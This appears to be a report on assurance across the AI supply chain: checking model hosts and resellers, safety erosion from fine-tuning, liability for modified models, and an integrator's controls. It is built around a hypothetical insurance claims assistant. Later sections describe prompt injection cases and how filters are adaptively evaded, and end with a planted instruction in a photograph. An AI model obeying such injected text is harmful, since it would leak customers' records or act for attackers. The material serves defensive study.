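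On November 15, 2025, all 1,703 tool calls that Fireworks returned from the model K2 Thinking were correctly formatted, compared with 85.76% at Google's Vertex cloud and 84.63% at Together. DeepInfra scored 100% for an earlier Kimi model but 86.91% for K2 Thinking on the same day, so a host's good result with one model may not carry over to another. Groq's calls for the earlier model were all correctly formatted, but its tool use matched Moonshot's less closely than Moonshot considers acceptable.

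Such results can occur even when a host is honest. vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* describes how an engineer ran Moonshot AI's published weights on vLLM, a popular serving program, and found that tool calls were "broken" at first. Moonshot advises hosts to use the right software versions and to force the model's output into the required format. It also says that its own service corrects the labels on earlier tool calls before the model sees them, so anyone who runs the downloaded weights has to do the same.

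Moonshot sells access to its own models, so it is grading its competitors against itself. But it publishes the test program and half of the test requests, so a host can dispute a bad result.

The company released a broader test with its K2.6 model. *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* attributes a significant share of earlier complaints to wrong settings, but says that differences between Kimi's own service and other hosts were still widespread. The new test has six parts, two of which use images. A full run takes about 15 hours on two servers with eight chips each. Hosts can also test a new model before its release, so they can fix faults before customers encounter them.

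Resellers are harder to check, because they may pass requests to another firm. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) studied "shadow APIs", unofficial services that resell access to well-known models, often in countries where the developer does not offer them. The researchers found 17 such services in the code behind 187 research papers. They tested 24 endpoints at three of the services, and 11 failed a check of the model's identity.

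Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 83.82% of a set of medical exam questions correctly through Google's own service but about 37% through the three resellers. The resellers' scores for harmful answers were sometimes lower than the official model's and sometimes nearly twice as high. An insurer that got its model through such a reseller could not rely on the developer's safety results.

Lin, Wan and colleagues (2026) examined ten commercial gateways in *Behavioral Consistency and Transparency Analysis on Large Language Model API Gateways*. Their classifier labelled 97% of answers from OpenAI's official GPT-5 service as GPT-5, but only 13% of those from one gateway. For GPT-4o, eight of the ten gateways charged the amount implied by their published prices and reported usage. Another charged $11.09 instead of $6.81, which is 62.8% too much.

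The most recent of these studies, *What the Middleman Delivers* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), covers answers, tool use and billing. In October 2026 the researchers tested 20 relays (resellers of this kind) that offered GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5 or both. Answers differed from the official service at seven of the ten cheaper relays and two of the ten that charged the official price or more. The difference between the price groups could be chance (p = 0.07), and the researchers did not choose the relays at random.

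Wu and colleagues repeated the tests 11 to 18 days later. Six relays failed both times, but some results changed. One relay that charged the official price had passed the test for GPT-6 Astra in the first round. In the second, it sometimes answered that the 2025 Nobel Prize in Literature had not yet been awarded, and sometimes answered the same question correctly. The relay may have been sending part of its traffic to an older model, although the researchers could not confirm this. A customer who tested the relay only once, before signing a contract, would have missed the change.

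Four relays returned tool calls in the first round even though the request had forbidden them. The researchers ran none of these calls. An application that opens claims should therefore check every tool call itself before acting on it.

For the same question, the official service reported 36 input tokens and one relay reported 4,418, of which 4,224 were cached. At the prices in the earlier example, the relay's input would cost about 17 times as much. The relay charged its listed prices for the usage it reported, so its customers paid for extra tokens. Wu and colleagues could not determine whether the relay had added hidden instructions to the question or inflated the count.

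### Ways to verify a host

Customers can run statistical tests without asking anyone's permission. Methods that give stronger proof need the host's help.

| Check | What it can establish | Cost | Who can deploy it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statistical comparison with reference weights | Whether the answers as a group differ from those of a trusted copy | Under $1 per audit for Gao and colleagues, plus a trusted copy to compare with | The customer alone |
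| Activation fingerprints | Whether the host used the stated model, prompt and precision for an answer | The host stores fingerprints and a checker repeats some of the computation | The host, with a checker |
| Hardware attestation | Which software and weights a protected chip loaded | Less than 7% extra computing for most requests on NVIDIA's Hopper chips | The host |
| Cryptographic proof | That an answer follows from a particular set of weights | Up to 15 minutes per proof for models of up to 13 billion parameters | The host |

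Statistical tests work best when a host changes every answer, but a dishonest host could replace only some. Wu and colleagues simulated a relay that secretly answered a quarter of GPT-6 Astra requests with another model, Luna, and their test detected this only 4% of the time. *API-TAIL* (2026) reports better results for two open-weight models. Its method scores how probable each answer is under the claimed model and checks whether too many are improbable. It detected a 10% substitution at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 settings, and its false positive rate was at most 6.9%.

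Customers risk wrongly accusing a host of changing the model, because a different system prompt or setting can shift the answers substantially even when the model is unchanged, as *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (2026) warns. Some changes to the model are also hard to detect. In *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026), a simple text classifier could separate compressed from uncompressed versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model almost perfectly, but it did no better than chance with the 8-billion-parameter model.

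Customers of a closed model have no trusted copy of the weights. They can compare a reseller's answers with those from the developer's own service, as Wu and colleagues did, or compare a host's answers with its earlier ones. The second method can reveal a change but cannot show that the host was serving the right model to begin with.

If the host and the checker share the random seed used to choose the model's tokens, the checker can examine individual tokens instead of large groups of answers. *DiFR* (2025) takes this approach, which requires the host's cooperation.

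In TOPLOC, an activation fingerprinting method, the host records a compact summary of the numbers inside the model as the model produces each answer. A checker with the same weights can later repeat the computation and see whether the numbers match, allowing for small rounding differences. This could show whether the host compressed the model without telling anyone.

With hardware attestation, a chip runs the model in a protected area and signs a statement of what it loaded there. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) considers this the strongest defence against secret model substitution. But it only works if hosts offer it and customers have a published fingerprint of the correct weights and software to compare with the statement. Researchers have also found ways to extract secrets from protected areas of chips, for example by timing the chips' operations.

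A zero-knowledge proof can show that an answer came from particular weights without revealing the weights, which would suit developers of closed models. zkLLM, the system in the table, takes up to 15 minutes to produce each proof. A customer standing beside a damaged car could not wait that long, but a host could prove a small sample of answers afterwards.

None of these checks can verify the whole bill. A system called CoIn lets a customer check the number of hidden reasoning tokens, and it detected up to 94.7% of false reports in tests. However, the host must build CoIn into the service, and CoIn can't confirm that the contracted model produced those tokens.

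Zhou and colleagues found that customers or application builders could deploy 20 of the 50 defences they reviewed without the host's help. Most of these protect an application against its own users or against malicious content. The review also covers 20 defences against the host or a reseller, and customers can deploy six of those alone. One is the test by Gao and colleagues, and the other five disguise or hold back sensitive parts of a prompt. Those five work on text, so they would not hide the number plate in a customer's photograph. The counts describe published research and give little indication of how well each defence would work in a commercial service.

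### Images and speech

Zhou and colleagues reviewed only studies of language models, and much less is known about hosts that serve images and sound. Gao and colleagues left image models to future work. Their comparison of text characters has no simple equivalent for images, since two good images from the same prompt may have almost no pixels in common.

An image service could advertise OpenAI's DALL-E 3 but secretly use Stable Diffusion 1.4, a much cheaper model. *Verify Claimed Text-to-Image Models via Boundary-Aware Prompt Optimization* (2026) gives this example and reports only one earlier method for checking which image generator a service uses. That method depends on a special test prompt from the model's owner.

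*Fingerprinting Text-to-Image Diffusion Models via Collapsed Generation* (2026) presents a test that identifies a model using only text prompts and the images returned. The test can still recognise a model after moderate changes such as compression or fine-tuning. This helps a developer looking for stolen copies, but it also means that a host could compress the image generator and still pass a customer's check.

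For models that read images, the best available check may be the developer's own. Kimi's check includes a five-minute test of reading text in pictures and a longer test for faults in how the host prepares images. Kimi's own service scores 91.0 and 78.8 on them, which gives other hosts a target. Shrinking photographs too far could hide a crack in a wheel, and a host that does this might score noticeably lower.

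None of the audits of hosts described here tested speech. A speech service may contain several networks, and the host could compress only the one that produces the sound. The transcript would then stay the same even if the voice became harder to understand. The software firm could keep a fixed set of photographs and recordings, send them to the cloud company every month and have people or another model score the results. It would not learn which model had run, but it would notice if the assistant became worse.

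### Filtering, monitoring and access to data

Customers cannot find out what data a host keeps by testing its answers. As Wu and colleagues point out, a reseller could store every photograph and still return perfect results. Customers therefore depend on contracts and published documents for this information.

AWS and Microsoft arrange the review of prompts to Claude differently, so the insurer's privacy notice would depend on which cloud it used, even though the assistant would look the same. The insurer would have to tell customers that AWS's staff might see a photograph of an accident if it used Bedrock, or that Anthropic's staff might see it if it used Azure. The insurer would also need to know whether the rules cover every form of the data. A promise to delete prompts after 30 days may not clearly include the transcript of a voice message or the picture the assistant generated in reply.

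## How fine-tuning moves responsibility

A developer's published test results describe the model it released. Once the specialist in vehicle damage trains that model on its own photographs, the claims assistant runs on a changed model, and somebody has to repeat the tests to find out whether the results still hold. Who can repeat them depends largely on where the specialist did the training.

### Full fine-tuning and adapters

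In full fine-tuning, every weight in the model can change, and the result is a complete new copy. An adapter is a small set of extra weights that works alongside the original ones, which stay fixed. The best-known method for making one is low-rank adaptation, or LoRA. If *W* is one of the model's weight matrices, with *d* rows and *k* columns, LoRA uses this in its place:

W + BA

*B* is a *d* × *r* matrix, *A* is an *r* × *k* matrix, and training changes only these two. The rank, *r*, is small. For a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns, full fine-tuning can change about 16.8 million weights, while an adapter of rank 8 has 65,536, or 0.4% as many.

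Adapters take little compute to train and are easy to share, and anyone with the same base model can load one. A host can also keep one base model and switch adapters for different customers. A test report that names only the base model would then omit the adapter, which also shaped the answers.

### Control of data, computation and weights

When a firm fine-tunes a model through a developer's interface, it cleans and uploads its data, and the developer does the training. *The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation* (Qian, Mehra and Liu, 2025) describes the usual terms: the developer keeps the tuned model on its own computers and charges separately for training and use. The developer can see both the data and the tuned model, but the fine-tuner never holds the model itself.

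The developer can also stop offering fine-tuning. According to OpenAI's *Deprecations*, OpenAI closed its self-serve fine-tuning to new customers in May 2026, and active customers cannot start new training after January 6, 2027. Existing tuned models will run only until OpenAI retires their base models. A fine-tuner that loses its model this way has to fine-tune another base model elsewhere and test the result from the beginning.

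A cloud platform adds a third party. In February 2026, Microsoft extended fine-tuning of OpenAI's gpt-4o and gpt-4o-mini for current customers of its Foundry platform (davevoutila, 2026, *Announcing extended support for Fine Tuning gpt-4o and gpt-4o-mini*). It had already promised to keep running tuned models after the base model's retirement. The same OpenAI model can therefore be available for fine-tuning on one firm's platform but not on another's. A specialist using such a platform would need its contract to specify who may read the training photographs, who keeps the tuned weights and who tests them.

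With downloaded weights, the fine-tuner controls the data, the computation and the result, and the developer may never learn that the new model exists.

### Weaker safeguards after harmless training

In 2023, Qi and colleagues found that fine-tuning OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo could weaken its refusals even when the training data were harmless. Researchers have since found similar effects in models that handle speech and images, although the size and direction of the change vary.

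In *Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs*, Roh, Shejwalkar and Houmansadr (2026) trained three audio models on recordings of ordinary questions. They played each model 520 harmful requests in a synthetic voice and counted how often it gave a harmful answer. After training on a random quarter of one dataset, the rate rose from 0.19% to 5.19% for Qwen2.5-Omni and from 7.69% to 13.85% for Audio Flamingo 3. Kimi-Audio's rate barely moved, from 4.62% to 5.38%. With half the dataset, Kimi-Audio's rate fell to 2.88%, and with three quarters it rose to 32.69%, so a fine-tuner could not have predicted the damage from the amount of data.

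The highest rate in the study, 87.12%, also followed training on harmless recordings. The researchers had picked those recordings to test which kinds of harmless data do the most damage, so the figure is weak evidence of what would happen in a typical project.

The form of the training data mattered too. Training Audio Flamingo 3 on one set of recordings raised its rate to 20.19%, but training it on transcripts of the same recordings lowered the rate to 2.12%. For Qwen2.5-Omni, text did more damage than audio in most conditions. The vehicle specialist could not safely assume that a result for one model or kind of input applies to another.

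The audio encoders stayed fixed during training, so the change must have happened in the language model that receives their output. Roh and colleagues measured a signal inside the model associated with refusal and found that it weakened after training. They conclude that the model still recognises harmful requests but no longer refuses them. The evidence for Qwen2.5-Omni is weak because the original model gave only one harmful answer from which to define the signal.

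If recognition does survive, that would explain why simply adding a written instruction to refuse harmful requests brought the rates on these 520 requests close to zero in the three tuned models where the researchers tried it. They did not test the instruction against people trying to get round it. If the software firm knew about the damage done by the specialist's training, it could use the claims assistant's standing instructions to repair some of that damage.

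Harmful training data have a stronger effect, and a text-only test may miss much of it. Gulati and Raval (2026), in *Narrow Fine-Tuning Erodes Safety Alignment in Vision-Language Agents*, trained a small Google model, Gemma 3 4B, on 1,500 pictures of faces with racist comments. Another model scored its replies to unrelated questions from 0 (harmless) to 100. The average was 70.71 for questions with images and 41.19 for text alone, though the two sets contained different questions, which may explain some of the gap. With the smallest adapter, the text score was only 1.19, so a fine-tuner who tested that version only with text would have found almost no harm in its replies.

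For image generators, the safeguard is often a change to the weights that stops the model from producing certain content. Alam, Saadi and colleagues (2025), in *SPQR*, applied 11 such methods to Stable Diffusion 1.5, an open-weight image generator, and then fine-tuned each version on about 5,000 everyday pictures with captions. They scored how well each safeguard lasted:

R = 1 ÷ (1 + e^Δ)

Here Δ is the change in measured harmfulness after fine-tuning. A score of 0.5 means no change, and a lower score means the model became more harmful. Four of the 11 methods scored below 0.5 after full fine-tuning, compared with two after training with LoRA. Seven scored below 0.5 after full fine-tuning with Arabic captions.

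These scores make the changes look larger than they are. The lowest score with the everyday pictures, 0.087 for one method after training with LoRA, corresponds to a Δ of about 2.4, which appears to be in points on a 100-point scale. More worryingly, image quality improved for all 11 methods, so a firm that checked only whether its pictures looked better would have had no warning of the changes.

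*How Robust is Model Editing after Fine-Tuning?* (2025) reports a similar reversal in FLUX, a newer image generator. Of 43 images labelled safe before fine-tuning, 12 fell into another category afterwards.

Specialist training can make a model more or less safe. *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) compared medical models with the general models they were built on. Safety fell in the Meditron3, OpenBioLLM and Aloe families but improved consistently in UltraMedical. Because the direction of the change is hard to predict, the paper's call for mandatory safety tests after medical fine-tuning seems right. The same reasoning applies to a model that advises drivers.

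### What each party can do about it

A developer that offers fine-tuning can screen the training files, test the tuned model before serving it and refuse to run it if it fails. Screening will catch a file full of racist captions, but it may well let through the harmless recordings that weakened the audio models. Testing the tuned model is more useful because it measures the effect of the training.

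A developer that releases open weights has to do its assurance work before release. It can fine-tune its own model to see what others might produce, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss, and try to build safeguards that survive fine-tuning. In *Erased but Recoverable*, Li, Xiong and colleagues (2026) looked for the parts of an image generator that ordinary fine-tuning leaves mostly unchanged. Their method removes unwanted content by changing only the other parts. They report that the content was then less likely to return after several kinds of fine-tuning, though the method does not guarantee that it will stay removed.

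A platform can restrict who trains or uploads models and can remove models. A 2024 workshop held by the nonprofit Partnership on AI and the code-sharing site GitHub produced an early outline of how to divide such tasks. *Risk Mitigation Strategies for the Open Foundation Model Value Chain*, by Srikumar, Chmielinski and Chang, assigns content filters to developers and fine-tuners, moderation of hosted models to hosting sites, and detection and abuse reporting to application builders.

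The fine-tuner can run the same safety tests before and after training. *SafeTune* (2026), which presents software for this purpose, calls the fine-tuner "the party best positioned to measure and repair" the damage. That is fair for a firm with the data, both versions of the model and some expertise. But a small specialist may lack the developer's test questions and would have to ask for them or find public ones.

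The fine-tuner can also publish what changed, but practice is uneven. *Safety Direction Adapter* (2026) started from about 2,700 public derivatives of four small open-weight models, filtered them by keyword, and scored the remaining models' documentation on whether it covered the task, method, training data and safety. Even among the better-documented models it then examined, only some had safety notes. For the claims assistant, a useful note would name the exact base model and the training method, describe the photographs, and give refusal rates for text, images and speech before and after fine-tuning. It would also say which standing instructions were in place during the tests, since these alone can change the result.

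### Adapters on public model sites

Sites such as Civitai and Hugging Face let people share adapters for image generators. One person can train an adapter for a developer's model and upload it, and another can download it and make pictures of a real person. The developer has no contract with the person pictured and may not know that the adapter's maker or user exists. It can attach a licence forbidding such use, but Srikumar and colleagues warn that these licences may have little practical effect because they are hard to enforce.

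*Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025) counted 34,439 models on Civitai that their creators had tagged "Celebrity", with 14.9 million downloads between November 2022 and the end of 2024. Creators had labelled 80% of these models as LoRA adapters, and some reported training with as few as 20 pictures. The researchers relied on tags and descriptions and did not generate any images, so they could not count the pictures people made with the models.

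The uploads came from 2,804 accounts. One account had uploaded 975 models, while almost half had uploaded just one. Closing the busiest accounts would have removed many models quickly, but enforcing a rule that depended on finding each creator would have meant tracking down well over a thousand people who had each uploaded a single model.

Hugging Face prohibited content published without the consent of the people shown, yet Hawkins and colleagues found almost 200 models of identifiable people there. Civitai's rules were clearer about the example images on its pages than about the models themselves, so an uploader could comply by choosing modest examples.

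Civitai later banned models of real people. *Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI* (2025) cites reports that about 5,000 of them then moved to Hugging Face, and notes that copies remain on users' computers. A site can act faster than anyone else in this chain because it can stop downloads without first finding the creator. But it controls only the copies it hosts, and a ban may send the files to another site.

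### Who should answer for a modified model

Some argue that the developer should be responsible because it can foresee that others will modify its model. Researchers have known since 2023 that fine-tuning can weaken safeguards, and some developers sell fine-tuning as a service. Large developers are also few, and they have the money and staff to reduce the risk. Others argue that whoever changes a model is responsible for the result, because only that party knows what data it used and why.

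Williams, Schuett and Anderljung (2025), in *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers*, find difficulties with holding either the original developer or the modifier responsible. A developer cannot predict every modification, and if it had to answer for all of them it might forbid useful ones. The firms and individuals who modify models are numerous and varied, and may not know enough about the base model to find the risks they have created. Williams and colleagues would require developers to reduce the risks from modification. They would also offer guidance to everyone, and regulate modifiers only where they could still raise risk to an unacceptable level. EU law uses the amount of computation in a modification to decide when the modifier takes on a developer's duties.

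When fine-tuning happens through a closed interface, there is a strong case for holding the developer responsible, because it has the training data and the tuned weights and can switch the model off. If the claims assistant begins to help callers invent injuries after the specialist's training, the developer could have found this by repeating its own refusal tests. But the developer could not have known that the specialist had labelled bent wheels as scratched, so the specialist should answer for that mistake, even though the training ran on the developer's computers.

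The developer of an open-weight model can do much less once the model is released. It should still answer for what it could have done beforehand, such as testing foreseeable modifications and describing the results honestly. Holding it responsible for every later derivative would require it to control people it cannot identify. The rule that the modifier is responsible for the result works well for the vehicle specialist, a known firm that sells its model under contract, but badly for an anonymous account on Civitai. The account's owner may deserve the blame, but a victim who wants the adapter taken down needs the site to act.

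### The effect of regulating only one party

A rule for the fine-tuner can also change how the developer behaves. Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, study this with a game between a developer and a fine-tuner. A regulator first announces a minimum level of safety for one or both. The two firms agree how to share revenue, the developer invests in safety, and then the fine-tuner decides how much to add. Either can walk away, in which case both get nothing. In the simplest version their gains are:

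Developer: δrb₁ − c₀b₀²

Fine-tuner: (1 − δ)rb₁ − c₁(b₁ − b₀)²

The developer brings safety to *b₀* and the fine-tuner raises it to *b₁*. Each unit of final safety earns revenue *r*, and the developer receives a share δ of that revenue. The parameters *c₀* and *c₁* set the developer's and fine-tuner's costs. These costs rise with the square of the improvement, so each further improvement is more expensive than the one before.

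Suppose that *r*, *c₀* and *c₁* all equal 1 and the firms split revenue equally. Without regulation, each firm does best by contributing 0.25, and final safety is 0.50. Now suppose the regulator requires the fine-tuner alone to reach 0.49. If the developer contributes nothing, complying costs the fine-tuner 0.49², or 0.2401. Its half of the revenue is 0.245, so it still makes a tiny profit and stays. The developer can therefore stop spending on safety, and final safety falls to 0.49.

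The same equations give these results for other rules:

| Minimum safety level | Developer's contribution | Final safety | Developer's gain | Fine-tuner's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.188 | 0.188 |
| 0.49 for the fine-tuner | 0 | 0.49 | 0.245 | 0.005 |
| 1 for the fine-tuner | 0.29 | 1 | 0.414 | 0 |
| 0.5 for the developer, 1 for the fine-tuner | 0.5 | 1 | 0.250 | 0.250 |

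A strict rule for the fine-tuner alone raises safety here, but it leaves the fine-tuner with no profit, so any extra cost would drive it out of the market. With suitable rules for both firms, safety doubles and both gain. The firms could not reach this result through a promise alone, because the fine-tuner moves last and would earn more by doing less than it had agreed.

Laufer and colleagues prove that, with costs of this form, some weak safety rule that applies only to the fine-tuner will lower safety however the firms divide the revenue, as long as each gets a share. They also simulate a version in which firms invest in both performance and safety. In one example with three fine-tuners, a minimum safety requirement for the fine-tuners alone made two of the three products less safe.

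Competition between fine-tuners can also affect investment. In the economic model by Qian and colleagues, two firms fine-tune the same developer's AI model and compete for customers. Policies that push down the firms' prices can reduce what each earns from fine-tuning, which can lead it to invest less in quality. Such policies help consumers only when computing or data preparation is expensive. The economic model measures the benefit to consumers and does not treat safety separately.

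The result on weak rules depends on assumptions that fit some supply chains better than others. Customers must be willing to pay more for a safer product, the regulator must be able to measure safety and enforce its minimum, and each firm must be able to work out how the other will respond. The result also depends on the fine-tuner only ever adding to the developer's safety, but ordinary training made several of the audio models and image generators less safe. The last assumption is that the two firms have agreed to share revenue. A developer and a specialist working through a paid interface come fairly close to this, but the developer of an open-weight image generator has no such agreement with a stranger who uploads an adapter.

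## What the integrator controls: instructions, data, tools and users

A model on its own can only return text, sound or pictures. The integrator decides what the model receives and what happens to its output. Because the claims assistant can look up policies and open claims, a bad output could expose or change a customer's record.

### The integrator's decisions

The software firm writes the standing instructions, which can make the same model noticeably safer. Anthropic found that safety instructions on claude.ai, its chat site, made Claude Opus 5 handle harmful requests better than it did through the API without a system prompt. An integrator that uses the API has to write its own safety instructions.

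Instructions can also make an agent more likely to follow an attacker. *MMA-SafetyBench* (Cui, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models as agents, which choose actions step by step, and placed forged alerts in the screens, documents and videos they were working on. The desktop agent's instructions told it to "trust on-screen prompts as necessary system steps". On average, the agents chose the attacker's action or produced the attacker's output in 55.2% of cases. More neutral instructions reduced this to 50.6%. Keeping the original instructions but adding a short rule to refuse malicious or illegal activity reduced it to 19.5%. The models included GPT-5 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet, which newer versions have since replaced. The researchers checked where an agent tried to click, not whether any damage followed.

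The software firm also chooses which documents the application retrieves. The assistant needs the customer's policy, but if it also receives a claims handler's private notes about suspected fraud, it may repeat them. Tools need the same care because a tool that can pay a claim could do far more damage than one that finds a nearby garage.

The firm decides who may log in and whose permissions the tools use. A lookup tool could run with the customer's own permissions or through an account that can read every policy. The firm also selects its application's guardrails. A filter that checks typed messages will miss an instruction in a photograph, so the firm would also need one that can read images.

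Some actions should wait for a person's approval. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes tests of agents doing office work with and without a policy on when to ask the user first. The policy cut unauthorised transactions from 38.0% to 7.4% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and from 6.8% to 4.3% for the newer Astra. It did not reduce Astra's rate of leaking data, which was 4.3% without the policy and 4.5% with it. OpenAI made these tests deliberately difficult, so the rates are not typical of ordinary use. The policy was only an instruction, so the model had to recognise when it applied. The software firm could instead write code that holds every payment until a claims handler approves it.

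Finally, the software firm decides what to log. To investigate a complaint, it would need to link records of the customer, the photograph, the retrieved documents, the tool calls and the spoken answer. The cloud company's log might identify only the software firm's key, not the customer.

### The deploying organisation's decisions

The insurer decides what the assistant is for. It could limit the assistant to collecting details of an accident, or let it advise on whether a car is fit to drive. It also decides which data the assistant may use, including whether a claim for a dented door justifies access to the medical report from an earlier injury. The software firm can enforce these limits but has no authority to set them.

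The insurer also employs the people who work with the assistant. Claims handlers who approve payments need to know that the assistant can misread photographs, and they need enough time to look at the photographs themselves. Customers need someone who can correct a wrong answer, and the insurer has to pass their complaints to the software firm in enough detail for the firm to find the fault.

With two firms involved, these duties can easily be left undone. For example, the software firm may build an approval screen and consider payments safe, while the insurer gives one person 400 payments a day to approve. A contract could specify who sets each limit, who builds it and who checks that it works.

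### Prompt injection and the single stream

In a prompt injection attack, a model follows instructions that an attacker has put in its input. *Hijacking Large Audio-Language Models via Context-Agnostic and Imperceptible Auditory Prompt Injection* (2026) distinguishes direct attacks, in which the attacker is typically the user, from indirect ones, in which an outsider plants instructions in data the model will process.

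In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (2025), David C of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre compares prompt injection with SQL injection, an older attack in which text typed into a web form runs as a database command. Programmers can prevent SQL injection by sending the command and the typed text separately, so that the database never interprets the text as a command. Language models have no such separation, because they receive everything in the application's request as one sequence and predict the next token from all of it. David C therefore thinks that prompt injection may never be completely preventable.

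Developers can train models to give priority to an integrator's instructions, and integrators can mark outside content as data. Both measures make attacks harder, but they still rely on the model to identify which words to follow. The developer also cannot know which content an application should trust, because only the integrator knows where the words came from. For example, "Close this claim" is a proper instruction when a claims handler types it, but may be an attack when it appears in a garage's letter.

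The attacker may need very little access. Vissers and Van hamme (2026), in *How we helped Bunq secure their financial AI assistant*, describe a test at Bunq, an online bank with more than 20 million customers. The testers sent a customer €0.02 and put instructions in the payment description. When the customer asked about recent transactions, the assistant read the description, and the instructions could make it deliver a convincing phishing message. Vissers and Van hamme's company sells protection against such attacks, but criminals are trying similar methods. Mascellino (2026), in *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails*, reports that the security company Barracuda has found phishing emails written to manipulate both people and their AI assistants.

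Attackers can also use images. *Repeat-After-Me* (2026) describes an image attack that made GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro call tools for the attacker at least 47% of the time and extracted private information even more often. However, *Render Before Reading* (2026) reports that turning untrusted text into an image before a model reads it made ordinary text attacks much less successful. This may help with a garage's letter, but it offers no protection when the attacker designs the image.

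Sound poses a further difficulty because a customer's recording is supposed to contain instructions, but it can also pick up speech from a radio or another person at the roadside. Choosing a more advanced model may not help. In tests in *Piggybacking on Perception* (2026), Gemini 3 Pro was vulnerable to a wider range of audio attacks than the lighter Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite.

### How far better models help

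The newest models resist prompt injection much better than earlier ones. OpenAI's automated attacker failed in 99.79% of its indirect attempts against GPT-6 Astra, compared with 96.23% against GPT-5.6 Sol. In a test by the security company Gray Swan, the estimated chance that at least one of 15 attempts would succeed was 8.5% for Astra and 27.0% for Sol. The Decoder reports 2.0% for Claude Opus 5 in Gray Swan's test, and no successful attacks in 129 browser scenarios that Anthropic ran with its own software.

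Even a very low failure rate matters if an attacker can keep trying. If each attempt against Astra had an independent 0.21% chance of success, an attacker would have a 50% chance of succeeding at least once in about 330 attempts. The software firm could make this much harder by limiting how many photographs one account can send.

Results also depend heavily on the application. VentureBeat reports that Claude Opus 4.6, an older model, resisted all 200 attacks in a restricted coding environment. When the model operated a computer through a graphical interface without extra safeguards, a single attack succeeded 17.8% of the time. An integrator that saw only the coding result would underestimate the risk of an assistant that operates a graphical interface.

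### Filters and limits on action

An integrator can try to stop hostile content from reaching the model, or limit what the application can do if the model follows that content. Filters can help with the first approach. In *Beyond Single-Model Injection* (2026), a filter between agents reduced the success rate of indirect attacks from 43% to 9.5%.

However, attackers can adapt to a filter. *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (Zhang, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) tested filters, warning prompts and checks on proposed actions, using agents built on a small open-weight model. The attacks used ordinary-looking pop-ups, such as a request to sign in again, whose buttons led to a harmful page or download. An attacking program used information about how each defence worked to revise a pop-up over up to ten rounds. Its attacks succeeded about 92% of the time on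 average, roughly as often as fixed attacks did with no defence. Against one filter, SnapGuard, fixed attacks on browser agents succeeded 15.9% of the time and adapted attacks 80.6%.

Zhang and colleagues then retrained another filter on their attack pages. It stopped every attack but also wrongly flagged 39% to 77% of harmless versions of the pop-ups, depending on the type of agent. The comparison used the fixed attacks, so it is unclear whether the retrained filter would stop an attacker who adapted again. A claims assistant with a similar filter might reject many photographs of garage notices and warning labels sent by honest customers.

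OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) argues that filters usually miss well-developed attacks, because recognising one can be as hard as recognising a lie. It compares an AI agent with a customer-service worker who can issue refunds. The employer expects some customers to deceive the worker, so a separate system caps the refunds. OpenAI recommends that integrators build the same controls for an agent that a human worker would have in the same job.

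For the second approach, David C passes on the rule that when a model processes information from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's. An assistant reading a letter from an unknown garage would then have no more access than the garage. A related design divides the work between two agents, so that the one reading untrusted content has no access to the dangerous tools. *Agent Privilege Separation in OpenClaw* (2026) reports that this separation alone reduced attack success by a factor of 323. Injected content still reached the first agent's summaries 63.7% of the time, so the protection depended on the second agent being unable to act on it.

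### A permission-limiting design

Xu, Liu and Nakayama (2026), in *CapLite*, present a design in which a model proposes actions and ordinary code decides whether to allow them. Suppose a customer writes, "Open a claim on policy 5521 for the damage in the garage's report." CapLite would handle the request as follows:

1. Code sorts the tools into those that only read and those that write, meaning that they change something or send something out. For each write tool, it marks the fields that determine whom or what the action affects, such as a policy number, recipient or amount. Xu and colleagues call these authority fields.
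2. A planner, which is the model working from only the request and the tool descriptions, lists the actions needed. It plans to open one claim, and nothing later can add another write.
3. A reader, the same model in another role, uses read-only tools to fetch the garage's report. Any hostile instructions in the report enter here.
4. Code extracts possible values for the fields still empty. For authority fields, it keeps only values that appear in the customer's request. The model chooses from this list and separately writes free text, such as the description of the damage.
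5. Code checks the action before it runs. If the request does not state a necessary value, the application asks the customer to confirm it.

For a request *q*, let *W(q)* be the planned writes and *G(q)* the values stated in the request. Apart from values that the customer confirms, the main rule is:

Allow write *w* only if *w* ∈ *W(q)* and *a* ∈ *G(q)* for every authority field *a* in *w*

An instruction in the garage's report to pay £2,000 to a stranger fails because the payment was not in the plan. An instruction there to open the claim on policy 5522 fails because the customer wrote 5521.

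Xu and colleagues tested CapLite with 15 open-weight models on simulated office, messaging, banking and travel tasks. None of 13,935 attacks succeeded, compared with 2,322 when the same models had no defence. But even without any attack, CapLite more than halved the share of tasks the agents completed, from 59.4% to 28.1%. CaMeL, an earlier design that runs a model-written program under strict rules, completed 24.9% and let 20 attacks through. CapLite used fewer tokens than the undefended agents, so its main drawback was the drop in completed tasks.

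In 43% of CapLite's failures without an attack, the plan omitted a necessary action. Larger models might plan better, as 13 of the 15 tested had no more than 12 billion parameters. But part of the loss comes from the design, because a plan made before reading anything cannot adapt to what the report contains. *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (2026) finds the same weakness in other designs that isolate planning from untrusted content. With such a design, the claims assistant would struggle to choose between opening a claim and sending a tow truck based on a photograph.

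With CapLite, hostile text can still change which records the model looks up and influence the final answer. The assistant could, for example, tell a customer that a damaged car is safe to drive. CapLite's tests used text, as did those of another defence, *AgentVisor* (2026), which leaves images and audio to future work.

### A photograph that exposes another customer's record

Suppose a man with a genuine policy uploads a photograph of his dented car door and types only "Please look at this." In the photograph, a printed notice on the car seat says that his claim has been merged with another policy and that the assistant should read out the details of both.

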